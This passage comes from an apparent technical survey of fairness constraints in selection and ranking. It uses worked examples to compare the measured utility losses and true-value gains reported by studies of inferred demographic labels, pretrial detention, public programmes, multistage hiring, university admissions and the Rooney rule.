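FairExpec's high score at the maximum noise level should be interpreted carefully. At that level the labels are coin flips, so only utility carries information about race. The algorithm can increase the expected number of Black candidates only by choosing more people from the lower ranges of utility, where a larger share of candidates are Black. This puts more Black candidates on the shortlist but passes over strong Black candidates in favour of weaker ones, which a selector with accurate labels would never need to do.

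### A smaller adjustment in image search

The image-search experiment had a milder imbalance. Mehrotra and Celis took Google's top 100 images for 96 occupations and kept the 41 occupations in which at least 80% of the images showed the same gender. They called an image stereotypical if it showed that gender, such as a female nurse or a male plumber. In each of 200 trials, the algorithms chose 100 images from a pool of 500, with a target of equal numbers of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical images. The algorithms used a face classifier to infer gender.

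Blind had an F of 0.48, which corresponds to 76 images of one kind and 24 of the other. Equal representation therefore requires 26 replacements. FairExpec reached an F of 0.86 and FairExpecGrp 0.79. The classifier's probabilities were somewhat inaccurate for these images because the researchers had calibrated them on all 96 occupations.

The rule itself should reduce utility only slightly in this setting. Suppose the pool contains five images from each of Google's 100 ranks, and 24% of the images at every rank are anti-stereotypical. With correct gender labels, the selector would take stereotypical images down to about rank 13 and anti-stereotypical ones down to about rank 42. Under the main utility formula, 1/log(1 + r), total utility would fall by about 3%, because an image at rank 42 still has 81% of the utility of one at rank 20, the cut-off without a rule. The surname experiment required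 about twice as many replacements, but its loss was much larger mainly because each replacement lost more utility.

### Later work with inferred groups

Real inference tools can produce worse errors than those in these simulations. In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) ran a LinkedIn ranking algorithm on lists of 3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 equestrians. They gave it race and gender labels inferred from names or faces, then checked the results against self-reported gender and the race that crowd workers perceived in photographs.

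On the chess data, every ranking based on inferred labels was much less fair than the ranking based on the reference labels, and one was less fair than even the original list. The tool used for that ranking had labelled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic, so the places meant for Hispanic men went mostly to other people, and Hispanic men were less represented than before the correction. Among the founders, all five people the tools labelled as Hispanic men were White or Asian.

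Measured ranking quality barely changed in any of these cases. A selector who watched only utility would have seen no apparent loss from the fairness rule, even though some of the people it was meant to help were worse off. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using inferred labels unless they are extremely accurate. They also doubt that using probabilities solves the problem, because a method that accounts for uncertainty may be fair on average over many lists without being fair in the particular list where a job applicant appears.

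Mehrotra and Vishnoi extended the probabilistic approach to rankings, where the top few positions matter most. Their method limits the expected number from each group in the first k positions, for every k, and allows more slack near the top. This slack is unavoidable because if two people each have an even chance of belonging to either group, both come from the same group half of the time.

They tested the method on rankings of 25 from pools of 500, using a version of F that gives more weight to the top positions. For comparison, they took the set chosen by Mehrotra and Celis's algorithm and sorted it by utility.

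| Data | No constraint | Methods that trust inferred labels | 2021 method, sorted | Ranking method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.75 | 0.68 or less | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Occupation images | not stated | 0.77 or less | 0.70 or less | 0.81 |
| Chess players, by race and gender | lower than all the others | 0.61 | 0.53 or less | 0.67 |

On the synthetic data, the ranking method kept at least 98% of the maximum utility. In both tests on real data, the 2021 method did worse than trusting the labels, partly because it controls only the total from each group and can leave one group at the bottom of the list. The probabilities were also badly wrong. Of the chess players whom the tools rated as more than 75% likely to be non-White men, only 31% were. The ranking method used the same probabilities and still scored highest, so they were useful despite the errors, but its score of 0.67 was far from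 equal representation.

Some researchers avoid inferring the attribute. *Fairness in Ranking* (2024) adds random noise to rankings to spread representation more evenly across unrecorded attributes. In one test, the algorithms balanced a list by age and sex, and the researchers then measured its balance by housing status. The conventional methods could not guarantee balance by housing status. Randomisation performed well by comparison, though it cannot guarantee any group a particular share.

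Other work since then has tried to improve the information about race. The standard method in the United States, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census data on surnames with the racial make-up of a person's neighbourhood. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) explains that the census table omits uncommon surnames. Mehrotra and Celis's simulation drew all of its candidates from that table, so it left out the people whose race is hardest to infer from a name. The paper fills the gap with embeddings, numerical representations that place similar names close together. *ℓBISG* (2026) instead estimates calibrated probabilities without the frequency table, using short lists of names typical of each group that experts or language models can supply.

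Language models can also infer race directly from names. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) tested them on a sample of 10,000 voters from the Florida and North Carolina voter files, with 2,500 from each of four racial groups, and they outperformed BISG. They also did so in Alabama and South Carolina, whose voter files are never posted publicly, so memorised records do not explain the advantage. However, the models assign each name to one category, so their output suits Thrsh but not FairExpec, which needs a probability for each group.

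Accuracy over a whole population may also overstate accuracy on a shortlist. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) cites evidence that BISG's errors vary with demographic and socioeconomic factors. People selected by salary or test score differ from the population on those factors, so probabilities that are right on average can be wrong for them.

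## Why measured losses range from negligible to large

The percentage of utility lost under a rule depends on how many places go to different people and how much utility each replacement loses. Both were large in the surname experiment, where the loss reached 33%. Other studies report losses below 1%, usually because the rule changes fewer places or because the people on either side of the cut-off are worth nearly the same to the selector. Some of the variation arises because the studies impose different rules and measure utility in different units, so a loss of 5% may refer to salaries, violent crimes or correct predictions.

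### Ten more hires from one group, and a loss under 6%

Aminian and colleagues simulated an employer who can hire up to 20 of 60 candidates, half from a majority group and half from a minority. The employer starts with a rough idea of each candidate's quality and can interview a candidate to learn their score. Utility is the total score of the people hired minus 3 to 6 points for each interview. True quality has the same distribution in both groups, but the scores of minority candidates understate it. In the main example, their scores are 70% of what they should be, so a minority candidate who deserves a 50 gets a 35.

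The rule required equal numbers of hires from the two groups only on average across rounds. The employer could hire twelve people from the majority group and eight from the other in a round when the majority candidates were strong, then make up the difference in another round. The rule therefore reduced utility less than an exact quota in every round would have.

Without the rule, the employer hired about ten more people from the majority than from the minority. If it filled every place, it hired 15 from the majority and 5 from the minority, so parity requires replacing five hires, or a quarter of the total. The rule reduced utility by less than 6%, so each replacement lost, on average, less than 24% of the utility of an average hire.

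The shape of the score distribution explains most of this. Candidates' expected scores follow a lognormal distribution, in which most people score near the bottom of the range and a few score far higher. The outstanding candidates in each group are selected with or without the rule, and they contribute much of the total. The rule swaps ordinary candidates close to the cut-off.

In a simplified version of the simulation, the employer sees all the scores without paying for interviews, and each group's scores follow its distribution exactly. Without the parity constraint, the best selection contains about 14 people from the majority and 6 from the minority, with a total score of about 1,023 points. Parity replaces four people who average 36 points, well below the selection's average of 51, with four who average 30. This lowers the total by about 25 points, or 2.5%. The percentage loss should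 be higher in the full simulation, which starts from a wider gap and subtracts interview costs from the total.

### Does the added constant flatter the result?

Aminian and colleagues added 20 points to every candidate's mean before scaling down the minority's scores. Adding a constant raises the utility ratio. In the simplified version, subtracting 20 points from every score and keeping the same selections would leave a total of 623 points. The loss would still be 25 points, but that would be 4.0% of the total instead of 2.5%. Increasing the reported ceiling of 6% by the same proportion would bring it to about 10%.

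However, the small loss is not simply a product of the constant, because the constant also widens the gap between the groups. Scaling to 70% takes 6 points off the constant for minority candidates only, which accounts for more than half of the roughly 11-point gap between the groups' average scores. If the simulation had omitted the constant from the start, the unconstrained split would have been about 12 and 8, and parity would have reduced utility by only about 1% in the simplified version.

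The loss becomes serious when the bias is extreme. If minority scores are only 10% of their proper value, the average minority candidate scores less than 4 points, while an interview costs 4.5 on average. Hiring from the minority then adds almost nothing by this measure. The employer can also satisfy parity by hiring fewer people from the majority, and Aminian and colleagues found that it may leave places empty. They suggest a floor below one half in such cases, which reduces the loss most when the bias is severe. These figures all use the observed scores, and parity raised utility in the same simulations when it was measured by true quality.

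### Pretrial detention in Broward County

In 2017, Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how several fairness rules would affect public safety, using data on 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. They built a statistical model, without race as an input, to predict whether the police would arrest a defendant for a violent offence within two years. They then fixed the share of defendants detained at 30% and looked for the thresholds that would prevent the most violent crime under each rule. They repeated this on 100 random splits of the data, fitting the model on 70% of the defendants and measuring results on the rest.

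A single threshold for everyone detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Under a requirement of equal detention rates, 17% of the detainees were people the single threshold would have released, and they replaced an equal number of higher-risk defendants. Violent crime by released defendants rose by an estimated 9%.

The number of replacements agrees with the formula for demographic parity. The detention rates imply that about 55% of the defendants were black, so the share of defendants replaced should be 0.55 × 0.45 × 0.22, or 5.4%. Since 30% of defendants were detained, this is 18% of the detainees, close to the 17% in the study.

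The 9% is harder to compare with other losses because it measures crimes that still happen, while the selector's utility comes from crimes prevented. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, put the violent rearrest rate in the same data at 21% for black defendants and 12% for white defendants. Combining these with the error rates in the earlier paper gives rough numbers for every 1,000 defendants:

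- About 169 would face arrest for a violent offence if released.
- The single threshold detains about 106 of them and releases the other 63.
- Equal detention rates involve about 51 replacements and lead to about 6 more violent rearrests.

Six out of 106 is a loss of about 5% of the crimes prevented. The same result can appear as a 9% increase in crime, a utility ratio of about 0.95, or roughly one additional violent rearrest for every nine replacements.

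The study also tested two milder rules. Equalizing detention rates among defendants who would not have reoffended replaced 14% of the detainees and raised violent crime by 7%. Equalizing them among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions replaced 10% and raised violent crime by 4%. This last rule added the fewest rearrests per replacement, about 8 per 100, compared with 11 under full parity. That is expected if each further replacement adds at least as many rearrests as the one before.

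Corbett-Davies and Goel also consider who bears the loss. In their example, 25% is the best threshold for everyone, but parity requires 16% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. Judges therefore detain some white defendants who pose relatively little risk and release some black defendants who pose more. If most violent crime happens within the offender's own community, black neighbourhoods suffer most of the additional crime.

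### The objection that arrests are a skewed measure

Courts and researchers observe arrests rather than crimes. If the police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, a black defendant may be arrested more often than a white defendant who behaves the same way. The model would then overstate the risk of releasing black defendants, and the estimate of 9% more violent crime would be too high.

Both papers accept this objection for minor offences, especially drug offences, but consider it weaker for violent crime. They cite Skeem and Lowenkamp, who found that the racial make-up of people arrested for violent offences matches victims' reports. According to Corbett-Davies and colleagues, it also matches what people say about their own offending.

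In the average replacement, the person released had an estimated risk about 11 percentage points higher than the person detained instead. Bias in the data could account for the whole loss only if it overstated the risk of the released black defendants, relative to the white defendants who replaced them, by about that amount. This would be a large error, because their estimated risks are mostly between 15% and 35%. A smaller bias would account for only part of the loss. The victim reports make a large error less likely for violent crime, but they describe whole populations and cannot rule out errors for defendants close to the threshold.

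### Public programmes that found almost no loss

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, reached a very different result. They studied four programmes that could help or inspect only a limited number of cases:

| Programme | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail, Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people | Race and ethnicity |
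| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Fewer than the 4,500 properties on the city's list | Higher- and lower-income neighbourhoods |
| Support for students likely to drop out, San Salvador | 10,000 of about 300,000 students | Students who are old for their grade, and others |
| Help for school crowdfunding requests likely to fail | 1,000 projects | Schools with more and less poverty |

The first three came from work with public agencies. The researchers designed the fourth themselves, using public data from the website DonorsChoose. In all four, utility was precision, the share of selected cases that had the problem the programme targeted. With a fixed number of places, the highest precision also means reaching the most people in need.

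The original models had disparities ranging from 50% in the jail programme to as much as 250% among the students. Setting a separate threshold for each group greatly reduced the disparities and changed precision by less than one percentage point. In the jail programme, well over half of the people on the list later returned to jail, so a one-point change in precision is less than 2% of the programme's utility.

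Rodolfa and colleagues equalised recall, the fraction of people in need whom the programme reaches in each group, rather than selection rates. This rule lets the group with more need receive more places. Suppose two groups have 100 members each, with 30 people in need in the first and 10 in the second, and a programme with 40 places can identify them perfectly. Equal recall gives 30 places to the first group and 10 to the second, so every place goes to someone in need. Demographic parity, which equalises selection rates, gives 20 places to each group. Ten people in need in the first group then miss out, ten people without a need are selected from the second, and precision falls from 100% to 75%.

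Rodolfa and colleagues offer two further explanations, which they did not test. First, with few places, the cut-off is high on the list, where many people on both sides of it are in need. A small change in each group's threshold can then close a large gap in recall without adding many mistakes. Second, the models may have predicted about equally well for each group. If a model predicts poorly for one group, the programme has to go much further down that group's list to find enough people in need.

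The test design also matters. The researchers chose the thresholds using one period's data and measured the results in a later period, as a real agency would have to. A rule that loses a little utility on the data used to set the thresholds may show no loss on later cases, because the scores predict those cases imperfectly. The differences were not statistically significant, but with a list of 500, chance alone gives precision a standard error of about two percentage points. The evidence against large losses is therefore stronger than the evidence that the loss is zero. The result is more convincing because it recurred across several periods and four programmes and, in the jail programme, across different list lengths.

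Using one model for everyone, with different thresholds for each group, was simpler and more reliable than choosing the model that had performed best for each group and combining the resulting lists. In the jail data, where Hispanic people made up about 11% of each cohort, choosing separate models often left a gap in recall, because past results for such a small group were a poor guide to future ones. The gap shrank when the researchers increased the Hispanic share above 20%.

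### How capacity changes the loss

The same rule can lose a lot of utility at one capacity and none at another. In the example with perfect predictions, demographic parity loses a quarter of the utility with the programme's original 40 places, but nothing with 20 or 60. With 20 places, it selects ten people from each group, all of them in need. With 60, it selects 30 from each group and reaches all 40 people in need, as the unconstrained optimum would.

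Real scores are not perfect, so the loss rarely disappears completely. For the two equal-sized normal groups used earlier, with means one standard deviation apart, demographic parity has these effects as capacity changes:

| Share of pool selected | Share of places that change hands | Loss per selected person | Loss per member of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44.8% | 0.270 | 0.003 |
| 10% | 36.9% | 0.201 | 0.020 |
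| 30% | 27.1% | 0.140 | 0.042 |
| 50% | 19.1% | 0.098 | 0.049 |

The losses are in standard deviations. The loss per place is larger at a more selective institution, because the higher-scoring group dominates the top of the distribution. The loss averaged over the whole pool is smallest when there are few places, because the constraint then changes the outcome for few people. Two studies could therefore analyse the same data and reach opposite conclusions about whether scarcity increases the loss from parity, if one averages over places and the other over the pool.

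Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-Constrained Fairness*, examined this with real data by varying the share selected from 1% to 100%. They express the loss as p × c, where p is the share of the dataset that swaps places and c is the average loss from a swap. p cannot exceed the share selected, the share rejected or, for demographic parity, the smallest group's share of the dataset. These limits keep the loss in accuracy small when almost everyone is rejected or almost everyone is selected. They do little to bound the loss in precision when there are few places, because precision is an average over only the few people selected.

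Across six datasets, the average loss of precision, in percentage points, was:

| Dataset | Equal selection rates | Equal recall |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Dutch census | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Law students | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| CelebA (face photographs) | 6.9 | 0.9 |
| Fitzpatrick17K (skin images) | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Equal recall lost less in every dataset, which supports the view that the choice of rule explains part of the gap between the public programmes and Broward County. Losses also differed widely between capacities, which the averages do not show. In four datasets, the loss was highest when few people were selected, but it peaked at medium capacities in the Dutch data and at high capacities in the law data.

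Goethals and colleagues found that tight capacity made the loss negligible only when the model was accurate enough and far more people qualified than there were places. A programme with 500 places and thousands of people in need meets the second condition, but an employer with ten places and only eight outstanding candidates does not.

They then changed one feature of the Adult data at a time. Making the groups more similar in their rates of high income reduced the loss. Adding random noise to everyone's data also reduced it, because a model that can barely tell candidates apart has little utility to lose. In the extreme case, a selector who chooses by lottery can adopt any quota without losing utility. A small loss may therefore reflect a weak model, and measurements made with older, less accurate models may understate what a better one would lose. Adding noise only to the disadvantaged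 group's data increased the loss, especially for equal recall, because the selector then had to choose from that group with very little information.

Shrinking the disadvantaged group also reduced the loss, because demographic parity gives a small group few places. Under equal representation, however, a smaller group increases the loss, as in the surname experiment.

### Parity at every stage or only at the last

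Employers usually shortlist candidates before interviewing them, and a rule may apply to the shortlist, the final selection or both. Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection*, compare parity at every stage with parity only at the end. They define the price of local fairness as

best precision with parity at the last stage / best precision with parity at every stage.

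The ratio is at least 1 because requiring parity at every stage rules out some selections that are allowed when parity is required only at the end. It measures only the additional loss from constraining the earlier stages and excludes the loss from requiring parity at the end.

A small example shows how requiring equal representation at the interview stage can lower precision. An employer has ten candidates from each of two groups, and two in each group are good. It can interview eight people and must hire two from each group. Résumés identify the good candidates in group A perfectly but give no information about which candidates in group B are good. Without a rule on interviews, the employer would interview the two good candidates from A and six people from B, and would find 1.2 good candidates from B on average. Precision would be 3.2 out of 4, or 80%. If it must interview four from each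 group, B, the group that benefits most from interviews, gets two fewer. The employer then finds only 0.8 good candidates from B on average, and precision falls to 70%. The price of local fairness is 0.8/0.7, or 1.14.

Emelianov and colleagues tested two-stage selection on the Adult, COMPAS and German credit datasets. They reduced each dataset to six yes-or-no features and showed the selector two at the first stage and more at the second. The selector ultimately chose 30% of the pool. They tried every combination of features and a range of shortlist sizes. Parity held on average, and the selector knew the true probabilities.

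In the worst cases, precision with parity required only at the end was 1.6 times precision with parity required at every stage. The paper's introduction describes this as a 60% reduction in precision, but a ratio of 1.6 corresponds to a reduction of 37.5% (1 − 1/1.6). In one example from the Adult data, the ratio was about 1.3, a reduction of 23%. The shortlist in that example contained about 33% of the pool and the final selection 30%, so the first stage settled almost everything, and the selector had to make that choice with very little information.

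The utility loss was usually much smaller when the selector knew each candidate's group from the start, because it could then take the best members of each group. A selector that cannot see the group has to equalise selection rates indirectly, by relying less on any feature that differs between groups, even if that feature is a good predictor. Removing gender from applications while requiring a gender-balanced shortlist can therefore cause a large loss.

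Without a rule for the first stage, the gap in shortlisting rates sometimes reached 60 percentage points, even though the final selection satisfied parity. Hiding group membership until the second stage usually narrowed this gap. The figures of 1.6 and 60 points are extremes among many artificial combinations of features, and most combinations had a small utility loss, a small early gap or both. Real employers also have more than two pieces of information when they shortlist.

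### University admissions in Chile

Mathioudakis and colleagues studied real applicants to a Chilean engineering degree and their later grades. They found that a bonus or an equivalent quota could almost eliminate the gap in admission rates by family income or school type with "little loss" in expected first-year grades.

The admission scores help explain why. The last applicant admitted had between 722 and 733 points, and any low-income applicant admitted because of the 30-point bonus scored at most 30 points below the applicant they replaced. Students with the same admission score also earned widely varying first-year grades, so a difference of 10 or 20 points is a weak predictor of which of two applicants will do better.

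Mathioudakis and colleagues measured the loss against the best formula for predicting grades, which was not the formula the university used. The engineering school gave mathematics a weight of 45% and high-school grades 30%. They found that the best weights for predicting first-year performance were about 24% for mathematics and 48% for high-school grades. A university that corrected its weights and introduced a bonus at the same time would recover some of the loss, and might admit students who perform better than those it admitted before.

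When the researchers targeted income, school type and gender together, the best bonuses fell to 16, 26 and 7 points. An applicant from a poor family at a disadvantaged school would receive 42 points in total, so separate bonuses can give some people a larger adjustment than any single bonus would.

These are predictions, because the university did not adopt the policies in the study. The researchers estimated the link between scores and grades from about 3,000 students admitted between 2010 and 2014 and used it to predict grades for the 2017 applicants. A bonus would admit some applicants with scores below the usual cut-off, for whom the university had no grades, so the researchers assumed that the same straight-line relationship continues below that point. The predictions cover only the first year, not graduation or later careers.

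Mathioudakis and colleagues also cite Wightman's 1998 study of nearly 25,000 law students in the United States. Students of colour had much lower admission test scores than white students, but the difference in bar exam pass rates was too small to justify the gap in admission rates. A loss measured in test points can therefore exaggerate the loss in later performance.

### The results side by side

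The losses below use different measures, so the percentages do not form a single ranking.

| Setting | Constraint | Gap without the constraint | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated shortlist of 100, with race inferred from surnames | Equal representation of four racial groups | About 72 places between the largest and smallest groups | Up to 33% of total family income |
| Simulated hiring, 20 places (Aminian and colleagues) | Equal expected hires from two groups | About 10 places | Under 6% of score total net of interview costs |
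| Pretrial detention, 30% detained (Corbett-Davies and colleagues) | Equal detention rates | 40% of black and 18% of white defendants | 9% more violent crime, or about 5% fewer crimes prevented |
| Four public programmes (Rodolfa and colleagues) | Equal recall | Recall disparities of 50% to 250% | Less than 1 percentage point of precision |
| Six datasets, averaged over all capacities (Goethals and colleagues) | Equal selection rates | Varies by dataset and capacity | 0.1 to 6.9 percentage points of precision |
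| Two-stage selection, 30% selected (Emelianov and colleagues) | Parity at both stages instead of only the last | Up to 60 percentage points at the first stage | Up to 37.5% of precision, in addition to the loss from final parity |
| Engineering admissions in Chile (Mathioudakis and colleagues) | Nearly equal admission rates by income or school type | Best bonuses of 30 to 35 admission points | Little loss in expected first-year grades |

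## When scores are biased or noisy and the constraint raises true value

A constraint can never raise total utility as measured by the selector's scores, but it can raise the true value of the selected candidates, because the people with the highest scores do not always have the highest true value. This can happen when the scores understate everyone in one group, or when they contain more random error for one group than for the other.

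### From measured loss to true loss

In the six-place example, suppose B's original scores are the true values and the selector sees lower ones. Equal representation then has these effects:

| Points by which the scores understate B | Places for A and B without the rule | Measured loss | True total without the rule | True total under the rule | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 and 2 | 9 | 517 | 508 | −9 |
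| 10 | 5 and 1 | 25 | 513 | 508 | −5 |
| 20 | 6 and 0 | 47 | 495 | 508 | +13 |

The rule selects the same six people in every row, so its true total stays at 508. The selection without the rule gets worse as the bias grows, because the selector passes over more strong candidates from B. The measured loss from the rule also grows with the bias, so it is largest in the one row where the rule raises the true total.

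The true loss is the measured loss minus the understatement times the number of replacements. In the last row, that is 47 − 3 × 20 = −13, a gain of 13 points. A constraint therefore raises true value only if the scores understate the newcomers, relative to the people they replace, by more than the average measured loss per replacement. That average is 15.7 points in the last row and 12.5 in the row above it.

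The best quota here is two places for B, not equal representation. It would produce the true optimum of 517 in all three rows, because subtracting the same amount from every score in B leaves the order within B unchanged. The best quota depends on the true values but not on the size of the bias, so a policymaker does not have to know how biased the selector is.

### One reserved place among the finalists

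The Rooney rule, which the National Football League adopted in 2002, requires teams to interview at least one minority candidate when hiring a head coach. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, examine when such a rule improves a hiring committee's finalists.

In their model, a majority group Y has n applicants and a minority group X has αn. Every applicant's potential is drawn from the same power law, with probability t^(−(1+δ)) of being t or more. A small δ means a few people are far better than everyone else, as with citations or record sales. The committee sees the potentials in Y correctly but divides those in X by a bias factor β greater than 1, then selects the k applicants with the highest resulting scores. This form of bias approximates Wennerås and Wold's finding that reviewers of fellowship applications scored women below men with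 similar productivity.

If the committee already has a finalist from X, the rule changes nothing. Otherwise it replaces the lowest-ranked finalist with the best candidate from X. That candidate's observed score was lower, which is partly a result of bias and partly evidence of lower potential. The rule raises true value if, even given that lower score, the candidate from X has higher potential on average than the finalist they replace.

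For two finalists and a large pool, the newcomer's expected potential divided by that of the person replaced is

φ₂ = α^(1−d) × [1 − (1 + 1/c)^(−d) × (1 + d/(1 + c))] / [d(1 + c)^(−1−d)],

where d = δ/(1 + δ) and c = αβ^(−(1+δ)). The rule raises expected utility exactly when φ₂ is above 1. Since φ₂ rises with β, stronger bias always favours the rule.

Take two groups of equal size and δ = 1. Then d is ½, c is 1/β², and the condition simplifies to

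(1 + β²)^(3/2) > 1 + (3/2)β² + ½β³.

At β = 2 the left side of the condition is 11.18 and the right side is 11, so the rule helps. The newcomer is worth about 4.5% more than the person replaced. At β = 1.5 the condition fails, and the newcomer is worth about 12% less. The threshold is about β = 1.85, so the reserved place raises expected utility only if the committee estimates candidates from X at about 54% of their true potential or less.

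The threshold changes with the size of the group and the number of finalists. With δ still equal to 1, it takes these values:

| Size of X relative to Y (α) | Finalists (k) | Bias factor above which the rule helps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.9 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 8.9 |
| 0.25 or less | 2 | Never |

The rule loses less value when there are more finalists, because the person displaced ranks lower. It loses more when the group is smaller, because the group's best member is likely to be weaker. The last row follows from the extreme case in which the committee ranks everyone in Y above everyone in X. The second-best candidate in Y is worth δ/(1 + δ) times as much as the best in Y, and the best candidate in X is worth α^(1/(1+δ)) times as much. Both fractions equal 1/2 when δ = 1 and α = 1/4.

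The effect of δ is less regular. With α = 0.3 and β = 10, the rule raises utility at δ = 1 but lowers it at δ = 0.5 and at δ = 3. When δ is small, candidates are so far apart that even a large bias seldom changes their order. When δ is large, the leading candidates in Y are close together, so a small group is unlikely to contain anyone better than the second-best candidate in Y.

Kleinberg and Raghavan also calculate how often the rule improves the shortlist when it changes it. The probability is about

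1 − ((1 + αβ^(−(1+δ))) / (1 + α))^k.

With equal groups and two finalists, 61% of the changes the rule makes to the shortlist improve it when the bias factor β is 2. When β is between about 1.55 and 1.85, most changes improve the shortlist, but the rule still lowers its average value. This happens because a replacement can add at most β − 1 times the potential of the person replaced, but can lose almost all of it.

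Reserving a place for group X, whose scores are biased downward, is harder to justify when potentials follow a power law than when they have an upper limit. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if potentials have a maximum and the bias keeps every score in X clearly below it, reserving one of two places for X raises expected utility in any large enough pool with equal groups. The gain can be very small. If each group has 100 candidates with potentials spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the committee would otherwise choose no one from X, the rule adds about 0.01 to a total of nearly 2.

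### Unbiased scores with unequal noise

A constraint can also help when the scores are right on average for both groups. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) studies scores that equal true quality plus random error, where the error tends to be larger for one group. This could happen because interviewers have less experience judging that group, or because its members' test results vary more from day to day. In the model, true quality follows the same normal distribution in both groups.

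Suppose two groups of equal size both have a mean true quality of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A test measures group B exactly but adds an error with a standard deviation of 20 to the scores in group A. The observed scores in A then have a standard deviation of 25, since 15² + 20² = 25². A selector takes the top tenth of the pool:

| Selection method | Share of A selected | Share of B selected | Average observed score | Average true quality |
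|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores, ignoring groups | 15.5% | 4.5% | 136.9 | 117.8 |
| Demographic parity | 10% | 10% | 135.1 | 121.1 |
| Best selection if the selector knows the noise | 4.5% | 15.5% | 129.7 | 122.1 |

The group-blind selector picks too many people from A because random error spreads A's scores out, so more of them land above a high cut-off. Many of those people scored above their true quality by luck. Parity lowers the average observed score by 1.8 points and raises average true quality by 3.2.

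Emelianov and colleagues prove that this holds for any difference in noise and any selection rate except one half, where group-blind selection already satisfies parity. The four-fifths rule does at least as well as group-blind selection but not as well as parity. When more than half of the pool is selected, group-blind selection instead takes too few people from the noisier group, because random error puts more of that group's members below a low cut-off.

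The proof treats average true quality as a function of x, the fraction of A selected. The number of places is fixed, so x also determines the fraction of B. The function is concave, with its peak where the last person selected from each group has the same expected true quality. An observed score in A has to be discounted to find that expectation:

expected quality = 100 + 0.36 × (score − 100).

The factor 0.36 is the variance of true quality divided by the variance of the observed scores (225/625). Because of the discount, the peak is at a lower x than parity, and group-blind selection is at a higher x than parity. Moving from group-blind selection to parity therefore brings x closer to the peak.

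In this model, parity takes places from the group with noisier scores, which may be the minority. If interviewers find minority candidates harder to judge, a group-blind selector who picks the highest scores will over-select them. Real selectors may behave differently because they may also be biased against the minority or may already discount scores they do not trust.

The theorem covers a final selection. In a second model, the employer makes a shortlist from the noisy scores, then learns everyone's true quality and keeps the best. Parity at the shortlist stage still helps if the shortlist is only slightly longer than the final list or contains more than half of the pool. In between, it can lower the quality of the final selection, because candidates with unreliable scores are more likely to turn out to be exceptional. The employer can drop those who disappoint at the second stage, so giving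 the noisier group extra places on the shortlist can improve the final selection.

In simulations where the employer ultimately chose a tenth of the pool, parity on shortlists of roughly 20% to 50% of the pool slightly lowered the true quality of those chosen. The loss never exceeded 2%, while the gain in other cases reached 40%. These percentages partly reflect the scale, because the simulations set both the mean and the standard deviation of true quality to 1. Parity on a long shortlist could also leave a wider gap between the groups in the final selection than group-blind shortlisting did.

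### Long-term results and the best quota

Aminian and colleagues simulated hiring in which the observed scores of minority candidates are a fraction ρ of their true quality. Parity usually raised utility measured by true quality. As the bias grew, this utility stayed nearly constant under parity but fell quickly without it.

In the simplified version of the simulation with ρ = 0.7, the four replacements lower the total observed score by about 25 points. But the newcomers' observed average of 30 corresponds to a true average of about 43, so the replacements raise total true quality by roughly 26 points.

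Very strong bias reverses the result because the employer then leaves places empty to satisfy parity. With 20 places, parity lowered true utility when ρ was below about 0.28. This threshold was about 0.18 with ten places and about 0.07 with five. The problem was worse in simulations with interview costs of 25 to 35 points instead of 3 to 6. In the main simulations, adding 11% more places at ρ = 0.2, or 38% more at ρ = 0.1, was enough to raise true utility above its level without the parity rule.

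Aminian and colleagues then varied the minimum share of hires from the minority. The best minimum for observed scores depended heavily on the level of bias, but the best minimum for true quality was near one half at most levels. They attribute the one-half result to the groups being equal in size. Under severe bias, a lower minimum gave better results because it gave the employer less reason to leave places empty.

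The simulations covered only groups of equal size, but the reasoning extends to unequal ones. If true quality has the same distribution in every group, the best candidates are spread across the groups in proportion to their size, so the best quota is close to proportional representation. Equal representation can then be worse than no rule. Suppose group B makes up a fifth of the pool, true quality is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 15, and the selector takes a tenth of the pool. Average true quality among those selected is 126.3 under proportional representation, 124.7 if the selector excludes B completely, and 124.3 under equal representation. No amount of bias against B would therefore make equal representation raise true value in this pool.

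### Rankings

Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2020), in *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, extend the reserved place to ranked lists, where people near the top count for more. Their rule sets a minimum share for the disadvantaged group at every point in the list. If the minimum is 30%, the group must hold at least three of the top 10 places and six of the top 20.

For any set of candidates, some list of floors recovers the full true utility, but finding it requires knowing the true values. Celis and colleagues therefore look for floors that require less information. They prove that when both groups have the same continuous distribution of true values, a group that makes up a share r of the pool holds, on average, a share r of the top k places in a ranking by true value, for every k up to the size of the smaller group. If true values are spread evenly between 0 and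 1, a floor of r at every position recovers nearly all the true utility in a long ranking, whatever the bias.

Their formulas also cover selection without ranking. Suppose each group has 500 members, the selector takes 100 people, and group B's scores are 80% of their true values or less. Because scores have an upper limit, at least 100 people in A then score higher than anyone in B can, so B gets no places and the total true value of those selected is about 90. Reserving half of the places for B raises the total to about 95.

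### Groups that overlap

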